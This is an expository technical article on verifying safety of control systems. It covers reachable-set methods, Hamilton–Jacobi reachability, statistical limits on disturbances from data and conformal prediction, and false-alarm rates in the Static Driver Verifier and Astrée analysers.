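A system with no disturbance might rotate its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, starting somewhere in an upright square. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the tool stores only this box, the next step rotates the box, and enclosing it multiplies its side length by √2 again. After eight steps the true set has made one full turn and is back where it began, but the stored box is 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area.

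This growth, known as the wrapping effect, comes entirely from the way the tool stores the set. The tool would fail to verify a requirement that the state stay within twice its original range, although the real system satisfies it by a wide margin. Narrower limits on the environment would not help, because the environment in this example adds no disturbance.

A zonotope follows the turning square exactly. But when a tool shortens the list of generators by boxing some of them, the wrapping effect comes back. Krsmanović and colleagues measure how much harm the boxing of a generator g does at the next step, when the tool multiplies the set by a matrix M:

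W(M, g) = ‖ |M|·|g| ‖₁ − ‖ M·g ‖₁.

Single bars take the absolute value of each entry, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries. In the example of the 45-degree turn, boxing the generator (1, 0) adds nothing to the set, because the generator lies along an axis and is its own box. Without boxing, the generator (1, 1) turns into (0, 1.41), which has no width in the first direction. Boxing it first gives a square that extends 1.41 in both directions after the turn, so boxing adds 1.41, all of it in the first direction.

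Their method, RAZeR, compares this way of removing a generator with another, which stretches some of the remaining generators until they cover it. For each generator, it uses whichever option enlarges the set less. On eleven nonlinear problems, RAZeR gave tighter sets than four established methods in almost all cases and took about 10% more computing time on average. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute its worse results on some problems to poor predictions of the next matrix.

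Althoff and colleagues describe how a tool can avoid the wrapping effect entirely for linear systems whose matrix never changes. The state after k steps is the sum of one contribution from the starting state and one from each past disturbance. In the halving example, the disturbances contribute at most b, b/2, b/4 and so on, which again add up to just under 2b. The tool can carry forward the starting set and a single disturbance set, neither of which gains generators. It adds each new contribution to a running total, which it never multiplies by the matrix. The work grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the tool doesn't need boxing.

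Nonlinear systems do not split into contributions like this, so tools for them usually have to keep simplifying the sets. Shorter time steps may not make the result more accurate. For a linear system, a tool that does not simplify the sets can make its result as accurate as desired by shortening the steps. Althoff and colleagues point out that this is generally no longer true once the tool simplifies at every step.

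### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward from the bad states to find every state from which the disturbance can force the system into them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a game between two players. One chooses the control input u and tries to keep the system out of the bad states, while the other chooses the disturbance d and tries to drive it in. At every instant, the disturbance player knows the current control input when choosing d.

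Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the set of bad states, negative if x is bad. The score of a run is the smallest value of l(x) during the run. The controller tries to maximize this score, and the disturbance tries to minimize it. The value V(x, t) is the score when both play optimally from state x at time t until a final time T. If V(x, t) is zero or less, the disturbance can force a failure. Otherwise, the controller can keep the system safe until T.

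Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, state the equation that V satisfies:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H(x, t, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V points in the direction of V's fastest increase. Their product is the rate at which the motion carries the system towards safer states. The controller maximises this rate, and the disturbance then minimises it. A solver starts at the final time, where V equals l, and works backwards. The second term inside the braces keeps V from exceeding l, so a run that passes through a bad state counts as a failure even if it ends somewhere safe.

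This calculation can be done by hand for the halving example, which has no control input and has l(x) = 3 − |x|. With b = 2, the disturbance can push the next state as far as 0.5·|x| + 2 from zero. With no steps left, V is 3 − |x|. With one step left, V is the smaller of 3 − |x| and 1 − 0.5·|x|, which is negative for any state more than 2 from zero. With two steps left, V is negative everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero. With three steps left, V at x = 0 is −0.5, which matches the forward calculation, where three pushes took x to 3.5, 0.5 past the limit of 3.

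The method handles nonlinear models and sets of any shape. It also produces a controller, since the u that achieves the maximum in H is the best response in each state. Because the solver works on a fixed grid of states, it doesn't have to enclose the set in a new box at each step, which avoids the wrapping effect.

The drawback of this method is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points along each axis, a system with three state variables needs about a million grid cells, and one with six needs about 10¹². At four bytes per value, one copy of V takes about 4 megabytes for three variables and 4 terabytes for six. Lin and colleagues solved a three-variable problem of this size, for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, in at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

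A grid also gives a weaker guarantee than a zonotope. The zonotope is constructed to enclose every reachable state, so any error makes it too large. The grid solution is a numerical approximation that improves with finer spacing, but it may be too large or too small. A cautious user would therefore leave a margin around the computed boundary.

### Two methods and one rover

Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated rover that drives at 1 metre per second towards a goal, with a round obstacle of radius 1 metre in its way. A neural network steers the rover using an estimate of its position and heading. The estimate can be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in heading, and the analysis treats these errors as disturbances. The task for both methods was to find every state from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given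 time.

For the set-based approach, Lin and colleagues used NNV 2.0, a popular tool for verifying systems with neural-network controllers. It ran the motion backwards from the obstacle, tracking it with zonotopes and enclosing the result in a box at every step, as its documentation recommends. To limit the resulting error, they cut the obstacle set into 100 slices by heading. For the Hamilton–Jacobi approach, they first computed a range for the network's steering command in each grid cell, covering every allowed error in the estimate, and then allowed the disturbance to be any command in that range. This also over-approximates, since some of those commands may never occur.

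| Time horizon | Unsafe region, Hamilton–Jacobi (m²·rad) | Unsafe region, NNV 2.0 (m²·rad) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

NNV's regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the other method's. At 2.5 seconds, its region had a volume equal to 29% of the state space in the test, compared with 9% for the other method. A rover starting in the difference between the two regions would be safe, but NNV could not certify it.

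Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, which adds error at every step. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because both columns include the obstacle, which takes up about 19.7 m²·rad. With the obstacle subtracted, NNV's region is about 4.1 times as large at half a second and 3.6 times as large at 2.5 seconds. Most of the excess is therefore present from the beginning, and it does not grow in relative terms.

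A second run supports part of their explanation. When they configured NNV to follow each piece of the set separately instead of enclosing all the pieces in one box, the ratio at one second fell from 2.38 to 2.04. But the number of pieces grew exponentially, and the analysis became intractable beyond about one second.

The Hamilton–Jacobi calculation was also faster. Bounding the network took 17 seconds and the calculation itself took 10, both on one graphics processor, while NNV needed about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. However, a grid works very well with only three state variables. With six, it would need a million times as many cells, while a zonotope would only need longer vectors.

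### What no algorithm can settle

Both methods can fail to give an answer, and a better algorithm would not always find one. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Althoff and colleagues list reachability as undecidable for many kinds of system, including some very simple ones. For linear systems that move in steps, the problem is decidable if the input may take any value, but undecidable if the input must lie in one of a finite number of points, lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

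*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies the question for systems controlled by a neural network. The network is built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It reads the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to any one of at most b next states.

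*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of an earlier paper, gives the full proof that no algorithm can decide, for every system made up of a neural agent and its environment, whether the system is bound to reach a given condition eventually. This is true even if the environment is deterministic. The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The state stores the tape to the left of the machine's head as the digits of one real number and the tape to the right as the digits of another. Moving the head shifts these digits, which ReLU networks can do with simple arithmetic. The system reaches its target exactly when the Turing machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts.

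The result means that no method can give an answer for every system, but proofs are still possible for particular ones. In the halving example, the invariant interval proves safety for all time.

With a fixed number of steps k, the problem becomes decidable. Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking whether the system stays safe for k steps is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a violation can demonstrate it quickly by giving the starting state and path, but every known method of proving that there is no violation takes exponential time in the worst case.

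Requirements that mix "on every run" with "on some run" within k steps are harder still to check. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Akintunde and colleagues showed that it is in coNExpTime, a class in which even checking a proposed violation can take exponential time. Their results leave open its exact difficulty between these two bounds.

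### When a freer environment is cheaper to analyse

Giving the environment more freedom can reduce the amount of computation, as merging two states of the traffic light did, or increase it. On a grid the reduction can be very large. Suppose a system with six variables divides into two groups of three that influence each other. A tool can analyse each group separately, treating the other group's variables as disturbances within fixed ranges. It then needs about two million grid cells in total instead of 10¹². The ranges usually allow combinations of values that the full system never produces, which makes the result more conservative. Bansal and colleagues describe methods of this kind that err in a known direction, so the result can still support a guarantee. They also report that for some systems the parts can share variables and still give an exact answer, and that this made it possible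 to analyse a ten-variable model of a hovering quadrotor.

Set-based tools use the same idea. Althoff and colleagues add that the ranges a tool computes for one part are often narrower than the ones it assumed, and that it can use the computed ranges to repeat the analysis of the other parts.

Giving the environment more freedom requires more computation when the tool has to follow each option separately. Akintunde and colleagues tested their method on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Once a second, neural networks advise the pilot to climb, descend or hold, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within a range set by the advice. For one piece of advice, the range is from a quarter to a third of the acceleration of gravity. The method needs a finite list of options, so they reduced each range to three values. That gives 3ᵏ cases after k seconds, or 729 after six.

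In the test where the aircraft stayed safe throughout, the run time with eight parallel processes rose from 0.6 seconds for k = 1 to 40 seconds for k = 4 and 797 seconds for k = 6. Because the range was reduced to three values, the "safe" verdicts cover only pilots who use one of those values, and a real pilot might choose something in between.

A continuous range does not have to cause this growth. In the halving example, the disturbance has infinitely many options at each step, but two numbers still describe the result. The work grows when the tool has to treat some states in the set differently from others. Suppose the thermostat's room starts at 20 °C with the heater off. If it loses exactly 0.2 degrees a minute, it reaches 19.4 °C after three minutes and the heater comes on, so the tool has one case to follow. If the loss can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a minute, the temperature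 after two minutes lies between 19.4 and 19.8 °C. The heater comes on in the part of that range below 19.5 °C and stays off in the rest, so the tool has two sets to follow, and each may divide again.

A tool can merge such cases, but this does not always save time. Akintunde and colleagues also tested an agent that crosses a frozen lake of nine tiles, two of which are holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the direction it chose or at a right angle to it. An agent that heads down from the middle tile can end up on the tile below, to the left or to the right. The state consists of nine numbers, with a 1 for the tile the agent is on and a 0 for each of the others.

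Putting all the branches into a single problem meant the solver had to start from ranges that covered all three outcomes. Each of the three tiles could then take any value between 0 and 1, so the ranges included states where the agent was on all three tiles at once, or on none. The ranges only guided the solver's search, so the final answers were still exact, but the search was slow, and proving that the agent avoided the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds. When the branches were checked separately, the program could work out each next state exactly, and the same proof took about 10 seconds.

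## Setting the limits from data

Tools that compute reachable sets take the disturbance limits as given. Engineers can get those limits from physics, a component's specification or measurements. For a camera and a neural network, measurement is usually the only option, and it supports a statistical claim about the limits rather than a guarantee.

### Physics, specifications and measurements

A physical limit holds wherever the law behind it applies. If it is colder outside the living room than inside and the heater is the only source of heat, the heat loss can't be negative. This gives a lower limit of zero without any measurements, but no useful upper limit, since somebody may leave a door open. A specification is a manufacturer's promise about a component, such as that a thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees. It holds only under the conditions the manufacturer states, and a worn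 or faulty part may not meet it.

Many models need all three sources. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) models a car brake on a test bench. Physics gives the braking torque as the product of the hydraulic pressure, the piston area, the effective radius of the disk and the friction coefficient. The hardware fixes the area at 5,104 mm² and the radius at 149.3 mm. The friction coefficient varies with the material, temperature, surface wear and any dirt or water on the surfaces, so its limits have to come from measurements.

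No physical law limits how wrong a neural network's estimate can be. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that an analysis with a hand-picked limit on perception errors cannot give a formal guarantee for the real system.

### Enlarging a model until it fits the recordings

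A model is reachset-conformant to a real system if, in every situation and at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. Safety proofs for the model then also hold for the real system, as with any over-approximation. Because nobody can list all the outputs of a real system, engineers can check conformance only against the recordings they have, as Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*.

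The engineer starts with a model that predicts a single trajectory and adds disturbances wherever that model might be wrong. The engineer then looks for the smallest disturbance sets for which the reachable sets contain every recorded measurement.

For the living room, this takes only subtraction. Suppose the heater is off and the temperature falls by 0.14, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.34 degrees in four successive minutes. The owner's interval of 0.1 to 0.3 leaves out the last value, so the upper limit must rise to at least 0.34. The thermostat tolerates any loss from 0 to 0.5 degrees a minute, so the proof still holds.

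With more variables, software has to find the sets. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes each disturbance set as a zonotope whose generators have fixed directions and adjustable lengths. Finding the lengths that give the smallest reachable sets is then a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Solving the linear programs for a simulated pendulum with 200 recordings of ten steps took less than a second.

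Reachset conformance considers each time step separately, so it can accept a recording that the model could not produce. Suppose a pendulum hangs at rest, and the model allows one disturbance at the start, which shifts its angle by +a or −a. The model's next two angles are then either both +a or both −a. The reachable set at each step contains both values, so a recording of +a followed by −a passes the check. A stricter relation, trace conformance, requires the model to reproduce the whole recording. In tests on a pendulum, the reachable sets of the reachset-conformant models contained 99% of new runs on average, but those models could reproduce none of the runs in full. Reachset conformance is still enough for a safety property, which a single bad state violates, but a requirement about the order of events needs trace conformance.

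Agreement with the recordings says nothing certain about the next run, but it does support a probability. Suppose the n recordings and the next run are independent and come from the same conditions, and the model has d adjustable lengths. On average, the fraction of new runs that the model covers is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

At most d of the recorded runs determine the solution of the linear program, and removing any of the others would not change it. A new run that falls outside the model would have been one of the determining runs if it had been in the data. The n recorded runs and the new one are all equally likely to be among them, which gives the formula.

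For the pendulum, d is 5. Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 recordings give at least 95% coverage, with a chance of less than one in a million that an unlucky choice of recordings gives less. Raising the coverage to 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

The brake study had eight recordings. The brake model has six unknown quantities, and with one adjustable length for each, the formula would guarantee an average coverage of only 1 − 6/9, or a third. Lützow and colleagues say that eight recordings are enough to demonstrate the method but too few for a useful guarantee. All eight used the same pressure command, so they provide no evidence about gentler or varying braking.

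A change to the design makes old recordings less relevant. If new measurements are available, the software can keep a chosen fraction of the old disturbance set as a minimum and enlarge it to fit the new data. Without new measurements, the engineer can widen the set by a margin based on judgement and repeat the safety analysis, but the wider set carries no statistical guarantee.

### Learning limits from drivers and from failures

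*Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen, Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) uses failed verification attempts to decide where a limit needs to be tight. In one example, an automated car moves into a lane in front of a human-driven car. The disturbance is the human driver's acceleration, which needs only an upper limit because braking by the car behind always makes the manoeuvre safer. The limit depends on the cars' positions, their relative speed and the automated car's heading.

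The method starts from the physical limit on acceleration. A falsifier, a program that searches for runs that violate the requirement, soon finds that the human can speed up and block the lane change. The software breaks the failed runs into snapshots and marks some of them as behaviour to exclude, while marking snapshots from a large database of real driving as behaviour to keep. A support vector machine, a standard technique for separating two groups of points, then draws a boundary that must keep every real snapshot inside it. The falsifier searches again within the new limit, and the cycle repeats.

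After four rounds, the falsifier found no more failures. When Chen and colleagues removed the collision-avoidance rule from the automated car's controller, the falsifier found a way to cause a crash, so the method does not exclude every failure.

The learned limit excludes some accelerations because they defeat the controller and no recorded driver chose them in similar circumstances. The limit therefore stays loose where the proof does not require a tighter one. But it is tightest where an unrecorded manoeuvre would be dangerous, so the result depends heavily on how well the database covers rare behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that a new snapshot falls outside the limit, assuming the snapshots are independent. Snapshots from one drive usually resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent snapshots would.

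The falsifier also samples at random, so its failure to find a counterexample is not a proof, even within the learned limit. A reachability tool could use the same limit to look for a proof.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

Errors in perception are harder to limit than acceleration, and a common test case is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. Lin and colleagues analyse a version in which the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and has a camera on its wing. A neural network, which researchers working on this problem often call TaxiNet, estimates two quantities from each image. One is the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the other is its heading θ relative to the centreline, in radians. The controller uses these estimates, p̂ and θ̂, to set the rate of turn:

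u = tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44.

An aircraft that is 5 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing straight ahead turns back towards it at about 0.065 radians (3.7 degrees) per second. The system fails if the aircraft gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. The analysis starts with the aircraft on the centreline and covers 20 seconds.

The disturbances are the errors in the two estimates. Suppose the network misjudges the position by a constant e₁ and the heading by a constant e₂. The aircraft then settles on a straight path where the controller commands no turn, which is at

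p = −e₁ − (b/a)·e₂ = −e₁ − 33.8·e₂.

A 1-metre error in the estimated position moves the path by 1 metre, while a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves it by 3.4 metres. A heading error of 0.3 radians would take the aircraft off the runway.

To set limits on the errors, Lin and colleagues ran the network on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane and compared its estimates with the true values. They then computed limits for different levels of coverage, the share of observed errors that fall within the limits. For each level, they used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to find the unsafe starting states.

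Higher coverage requires wider limits, which make more starting states unsafe. The start on the centreline remained provably safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, but the proof failed at 0.997.

Lin and colleagues then kept the coverage at 0.997 and tried other values of a and b. Some of these controllers passed and others failed. A controller that responded too strongly to the position estimate overcorrected when the estimate was wrong. One that responded too strongly to the heading estimate drifted off the runway while the network's estimated heading was along the centreline. This drift follows from the formula for the settled path, in which a larger ratio b/a magnifies errors in heading.

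### A covered frame is not a covered run

A coverage of 0.9968 applies to single images, so it is not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway for a whole run. A camera that takes 20 images a second takes 400 in 20 seconds. If the errors in these images were independent and each had a probability of 0.9968 of falling within the limits, the probability that all 400 did so would be 0.9968⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.28. In the other 72% or so of runs, at least one error would fall outside the limits, and the proof would not apply.

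Successive frames are not independent, because they show almost the same scene. If errors outside the limits come in long bursts, they affect fewer runs, so the probability of a fully covered run may be well above 0.28. In principle it could be anything from 0 to 0.9968. But a long burst is more dangerous than an isolated error. The aircraft moves 25 centimetres during one bad frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second, and the error may do no harm. A wrong heading estimate that lasts for ten seconds can move the aircraft several metres sideways. The coverage of single frames does not distinguish isolated errors from long bursts.

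The figure for single frames is also only an estimate, because it comes from a finite set of images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. For n independent frames and limits fixed in advance, the probability that the measured coverage exceeds the true coverage by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of frames needed:

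n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500. A measured coverage of 0.9968 would support a claim that the true coverage is at least 0.9868. The images would have to come from many separate runs, because although half an hour of video contains that many frames, they are far from independent.

The proof that succeeded and the one that failed had coverages that differed by much less than 1%: 0.9968 and 0.997 are two frames in 10,000 apart. By the formula, measuring coverage that precisely (ε = 0.02%) requires about 86 million independent frames.

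Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when coverage is close to 1. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a sharper formula in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. For limits that cover 99.68% of 34,500 independent samples, it gives a lower bound of about 99.5% on the true coverage, with the same confidence. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's, but it still applies only to single frames.

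### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a limit that a new observation will respect with a given probability. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The engineer first chooses a score that is large when the error is large, then computes it for K calibration examples. To get a limit that a new score exceeds with a probability of at most δ, the engineer sorts the K scores and takes the one in position

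⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For K = 99 and δ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score.

The method works because the new score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it can't exceed the limit. This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent examples from the same conditions satisfy this. The method also requires at least (1 − δ)/δ examples, which is 19 for δ = 5% and 99 for δ = 1%. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

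An example can be a whole taxi run instead of a single frame, with the largest error at any time during the run as its score. With 99 independent runs and δ = 1%, the limit is the largest of the 99 scores, and the error in a new run stays within this limit from start to finish with a probability of at least 99%. The frames within a run may depend on each other in any way. Geng and colleagues use limits of this kind as disturbance sets in a reachability analysis, so the reachable sets contain the true state throughout a run with at least the chosen probability.

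The alternative is to set a separate limit for each time step and add up the chances of failure. With 400 steps and a total allowance of 1%, each step can have at most a 0.0025% chance of failure. Conformal prediction would then need 39,999 calibration runs instead of 99.

If the largest error sets the limit, one bad moment can widen it for the entire run. Dividing each error by its typical size at that time reduces the problem, since the limit can then be wide at some times and narrow at others. Geng and colleagues argue that perception error often depends more on the state than on the time, for example when speed blurs a camera image. They divide the states into regions and give each region its own limit, while keeping the same overall probability that the limits hold for the whole run. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a tenth-scale racing car, their reachable sets were significantly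 smaller than those from limits that varied with time.

The 99% in such a guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration data, so the true coverage for any one set may be higher or lower. If the limit is the largest of 99 scores from a continuous distribution, the probability that its true coverage is below 97% is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. Lindemann and colleagues describe corrections that guarantee a minimum coverage with a chosen confidence, but these require a wider limit or more data.

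Conformal prediction also needs calibration data that the engineer has not used to build the model. Lützow and colleagues compared their conformance method, which uses all the recordings at once, with a version that set some aside for conformal calibration. They gave both methods 200 recordings of a simulated quadrotor and repeated the experiment with 50 different sets. The conformance method covered at least 90% of new runs in every case, while the version with conformal calibration covered less than 90% in up to 12 of the 50 cases.

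### When deployment differs from the data

All these guarantees assume that the system will operate under the conditions that produced the data. Statisticians call a departure from this assumption distribution shift. Collecting more data under the old conditions does not help, so limits from X-Plane images may not hold for a real camera, nor limits from dry days in rain.

Engineers can compare the limits with disturbances measured in use. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes maritime trials in which the researchers measured the disturbances afterwards. In two of 60 trials under waves, the disturbances fell outside the range assumed in the reachability calculation. According to the paper, this does not necessarily put the system outside its reachable sets, since a disturbance can exceed its limit without pushing the system in the worst direction. The control inputs in these trials came from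 the same distribution as in the calculation, so a less controlled voyage could produce more violations.

Changing the controller can cause a shift. If new values of a and b make the aircraft weave more, its camera records the runway from different angles, and the network's errors may change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the largest shift that a controller update could cause and allows for it in the new limits.

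This is a form of robust conformal prediction, which widens the limit to cover every distribution within a chosen distance r of the calibration data. In a simple version, r is the largest allowed change in the probability of any event. To guarantee 99% coverage when r is 0.5%, the engineer calibrates for 99.5%. If r is 1%, the engineer would have to calibrate for 100%, which no finite limit from the data can achieve. The method therefore suits small shifts, and someone still has to choose r without having seen the new conditions.

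Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. It can be less conservative, but the engineer must know how much more or less likely each input has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that this is hard to calculate, particularly for data with many dimensions, and that the difficulty has held back practical use. Camera images are an example of such data, with thousands of dimensions each.

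Adaptive methods instead adjust the limit during operation, widening it after an error falls outside and narrowing it while errors stay inside. They work under almost any shift in the data distribution, but they guarantee only the long-run average fraction of errors that stay inside the limit. A car could meet that average even if all the errors outside the limit occurred within a single minute.

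*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep r small by generating data for the current conditions. A robot moves among other agents whose behaviour depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic examples for the observed density, and the software computes the limits from those, then adds a robust margin for the difference between the synthetic examples and reality. In a crowd simulator, this led to fewer safety violations than limits from a single fixed set of data, and the margin was necessary even when the synthetic data were close to the real distribution. The method can adjust only to shifts that are reflected in the quantity it observes. If pedestrians start to behave differently at the same density, the margin has to cover the whole change.

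## Judging whether a coarse environment model will be enough

Limits on the environment can be true and well supported by data but too loose for a proof to succeed. Engineers would like to know this before they spend months on a model. Some of the best evidence comes from two industrial tools, one for Windows device drivers and one for aircraft control software. Both give the environment a lot of freedom, and their developers published counts of false alarms.

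### An operating system that may refuse any request

A device driver is the program an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware, such as a mouse or a disk. Drivers run inside the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. The paper describes Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV), a tool that checks whether a driver follows the rules for using Windows functions. One rule concerns locks, which a program holds while it uses something that others must not touch. A driver must not acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold.

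SDV analyses the driver with a simplified stand-in for Windows, written in C, instead of the Windows source code. In the stand-in, a harness calls the driver as Windows would, and stubs replace the Windows functions that the driver calls. Where a real function may succeed or fail, its stub can return either result, and SDV analyses both at every call.

*The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example in which a driver acquires a lock, calls an operating system function to copy 512 bytes, and then releases the lock. If the copy fails, the driver returns immediately without releasing the lock. The stub for the copying function copies nothing and nondeterministically returns success or failure, which is enough to expose the bug. A tester would have to make the copy fail on purpose to find the bug.

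The simplest harness calls any one of the driver's routines, with any input and from any initial state. A driver that passes obeys the rule whatever happened before the call. But many drivers set up data in one routine and rely on it in another, so starting from an arbitrary state can cause false alarms. For rules where this matters, SDV uses a longer harness that loads the driver, adds and starts the device, runs any one routine, removes the device and unloads the driver. This produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to analyse. It also covers less, because a real device handles many requests between starting and removal, and some faults may appear only after two requests in a row.

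SDV found a real error in the Windows parallel port driver that had survived code reviews and extensive testing. If a user pulls a laptop out of its docking station while Windows is closing the port, the driver reports the same request as complete twice. By the second report, Windows may have given the request's memory to another program.

A pass from SDV also depends on the driver never writing to stray memory addresses, which Ball and colleagues assume. Their tool analyses one thread of execution at a time, so it misses faults that occur only when two threads interfere with each other.

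### How the false alarms fell

In the 2006 study, SDV reported 206 defects in 126 drivers. Ball and colleagues investigated 65 of these reports with the drivers' developers and found that 12 were false. They attributed nearly all of the false reports to the rules and the environment model rather than the analysis engine. Some stubs left out a connection between two calls to Windows, so they allowed combinations of results that the real system never produces. The rules were also hard to write because Windows experts sometimes disagreed about them.

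*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) reports results for drivers written for the older Windows Driver Model (WDM) and the newer Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF), after Microsoft revised the environment model and the rules and replaced the engine. Both the old and new engines start with a coarse model of the driver and add detail when they find a spurious counterexample.

| Version of SDV | False share of reported defects, WDM | False share of reported defects, KMDF |
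|---|---|---|
| 1.6, old engine | 31 of 157 (19.7%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| 2.0, old engine | 51 of 564 (9.0%) | 0 of 271 |
| 2.0, new engine | 2 of 512 (0.4%) | 0 of 271 |

The first two rows use the same engine, so the difference between them comes mainly from the environment model and the rules. For KMDF, these changes removed every false alarm. Ball and colleagues credit the revised model and rules but do not list the individual changes. The comparison is imperfect because version 2.0 also has more rules (83 instead of 68 for WDM, and 102 instead of 61 for KMDF). Some of the test drivers also contain deliberate defects, which add true reports and make the share of false ones look smaller.

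The drop in false alarms on WDM overstates the new engine's improvement. Only five of the eliminated false alarms became proofs. Nearly all the others became inconclusive because the new engine ran out of time or memory or gave up. Across all WDM checks, 3.3% gave no useful result with the new engine, compared with 2.1% with the old one. Some of the old engine's proofs were unreliable, however, because it had wrongly excluded possible behaviour.

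*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) gives less favourable figures for version 2.0: 90% of the defects it found in WDM drivers were real, as were 98% of those in drivers for the newer framework. Even so, Microsoft could require its own Windows 7 drivers to pass SDV, which found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers after all the other tools had run.

The newer framework was easier to model partly because its designers wrote the rules while they were designing the interface, and tried to change the interface when a rule was hard to express. The framework also handles more of the routine work itself, so its drivers are smaller. Its narrow interface was a design decision, and engineers can seldom make such a decision about an environment they do not control.

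### When the requirement changes

Even a well-defined interface needs a model that suits the requirement being checked. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to extend SDV to memory errors. Many stubs could return a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, even where the real function would not. This did not affect checks of the existing rules, but a new rule against using null pointers produced numerous false alarms with the same stubs.

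False alarms also appeared for kinds of driver that SDV did not support, such as audio and camera drivers, because many of the functions they call had no stubs. Lahiri and colleagues estimate that modelling a new class of drivers takes several weeks to months, with help from specialists.

Angelic verification is a lower-effort method that reverses the usual demonic treatment of the environment. For each alarm, the verifier looks for a plausible assumption about the environment that would rule it out. For example, if a routine uses a pointer supplied by its caller, the verifier may assume that the caller always supplies a valid one. The verifier reports an alarm only when no acceptable assumption rules it out.

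The method suppressed tens of thousands of spurious alarms and left 112 confirmed bugs. In a test of the null-pointer rule on 192 drivers, 58 of the 61 reports were correct. But the method does not prove that a driver is safe, because an assumption that removes an alarm may be false and hide a real error.

Sometimes adding one limit to the environment model is enough to remove false alarms. Another rule concerns a priority level, which ranges from 0 to 31 on common PC processors. Lahiri and colleagues checked 797 driver modules and found three false alarms among 29 reports. Two of the three involved an initial priority of −1. Restricting the initial value to the valid range removed both without excluding any real behaviour.

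Microsoft no longer relies on SDV for new products. According to its *Static Driver Verifier* page, Windows certification now requires a different analysis tool, CodeQL, but Microsoft still supports SDV on older products.

### Sensor readings that may jump at every step

Astrée is an analyser that proves the absence of run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array, or computing a number too large to store. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes its design for control programs that repeat one cycle. At each clock tick, the program reads its inputs, calculates, and sends commands to the hardware.

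The environment model consists of a maximum running time and a range for each of a few hardware inputs. An input may jump from one end of its range to the other between ticks, which in such programs may be 10 milliseconds apart. The model does not describe how the aircraft moves.

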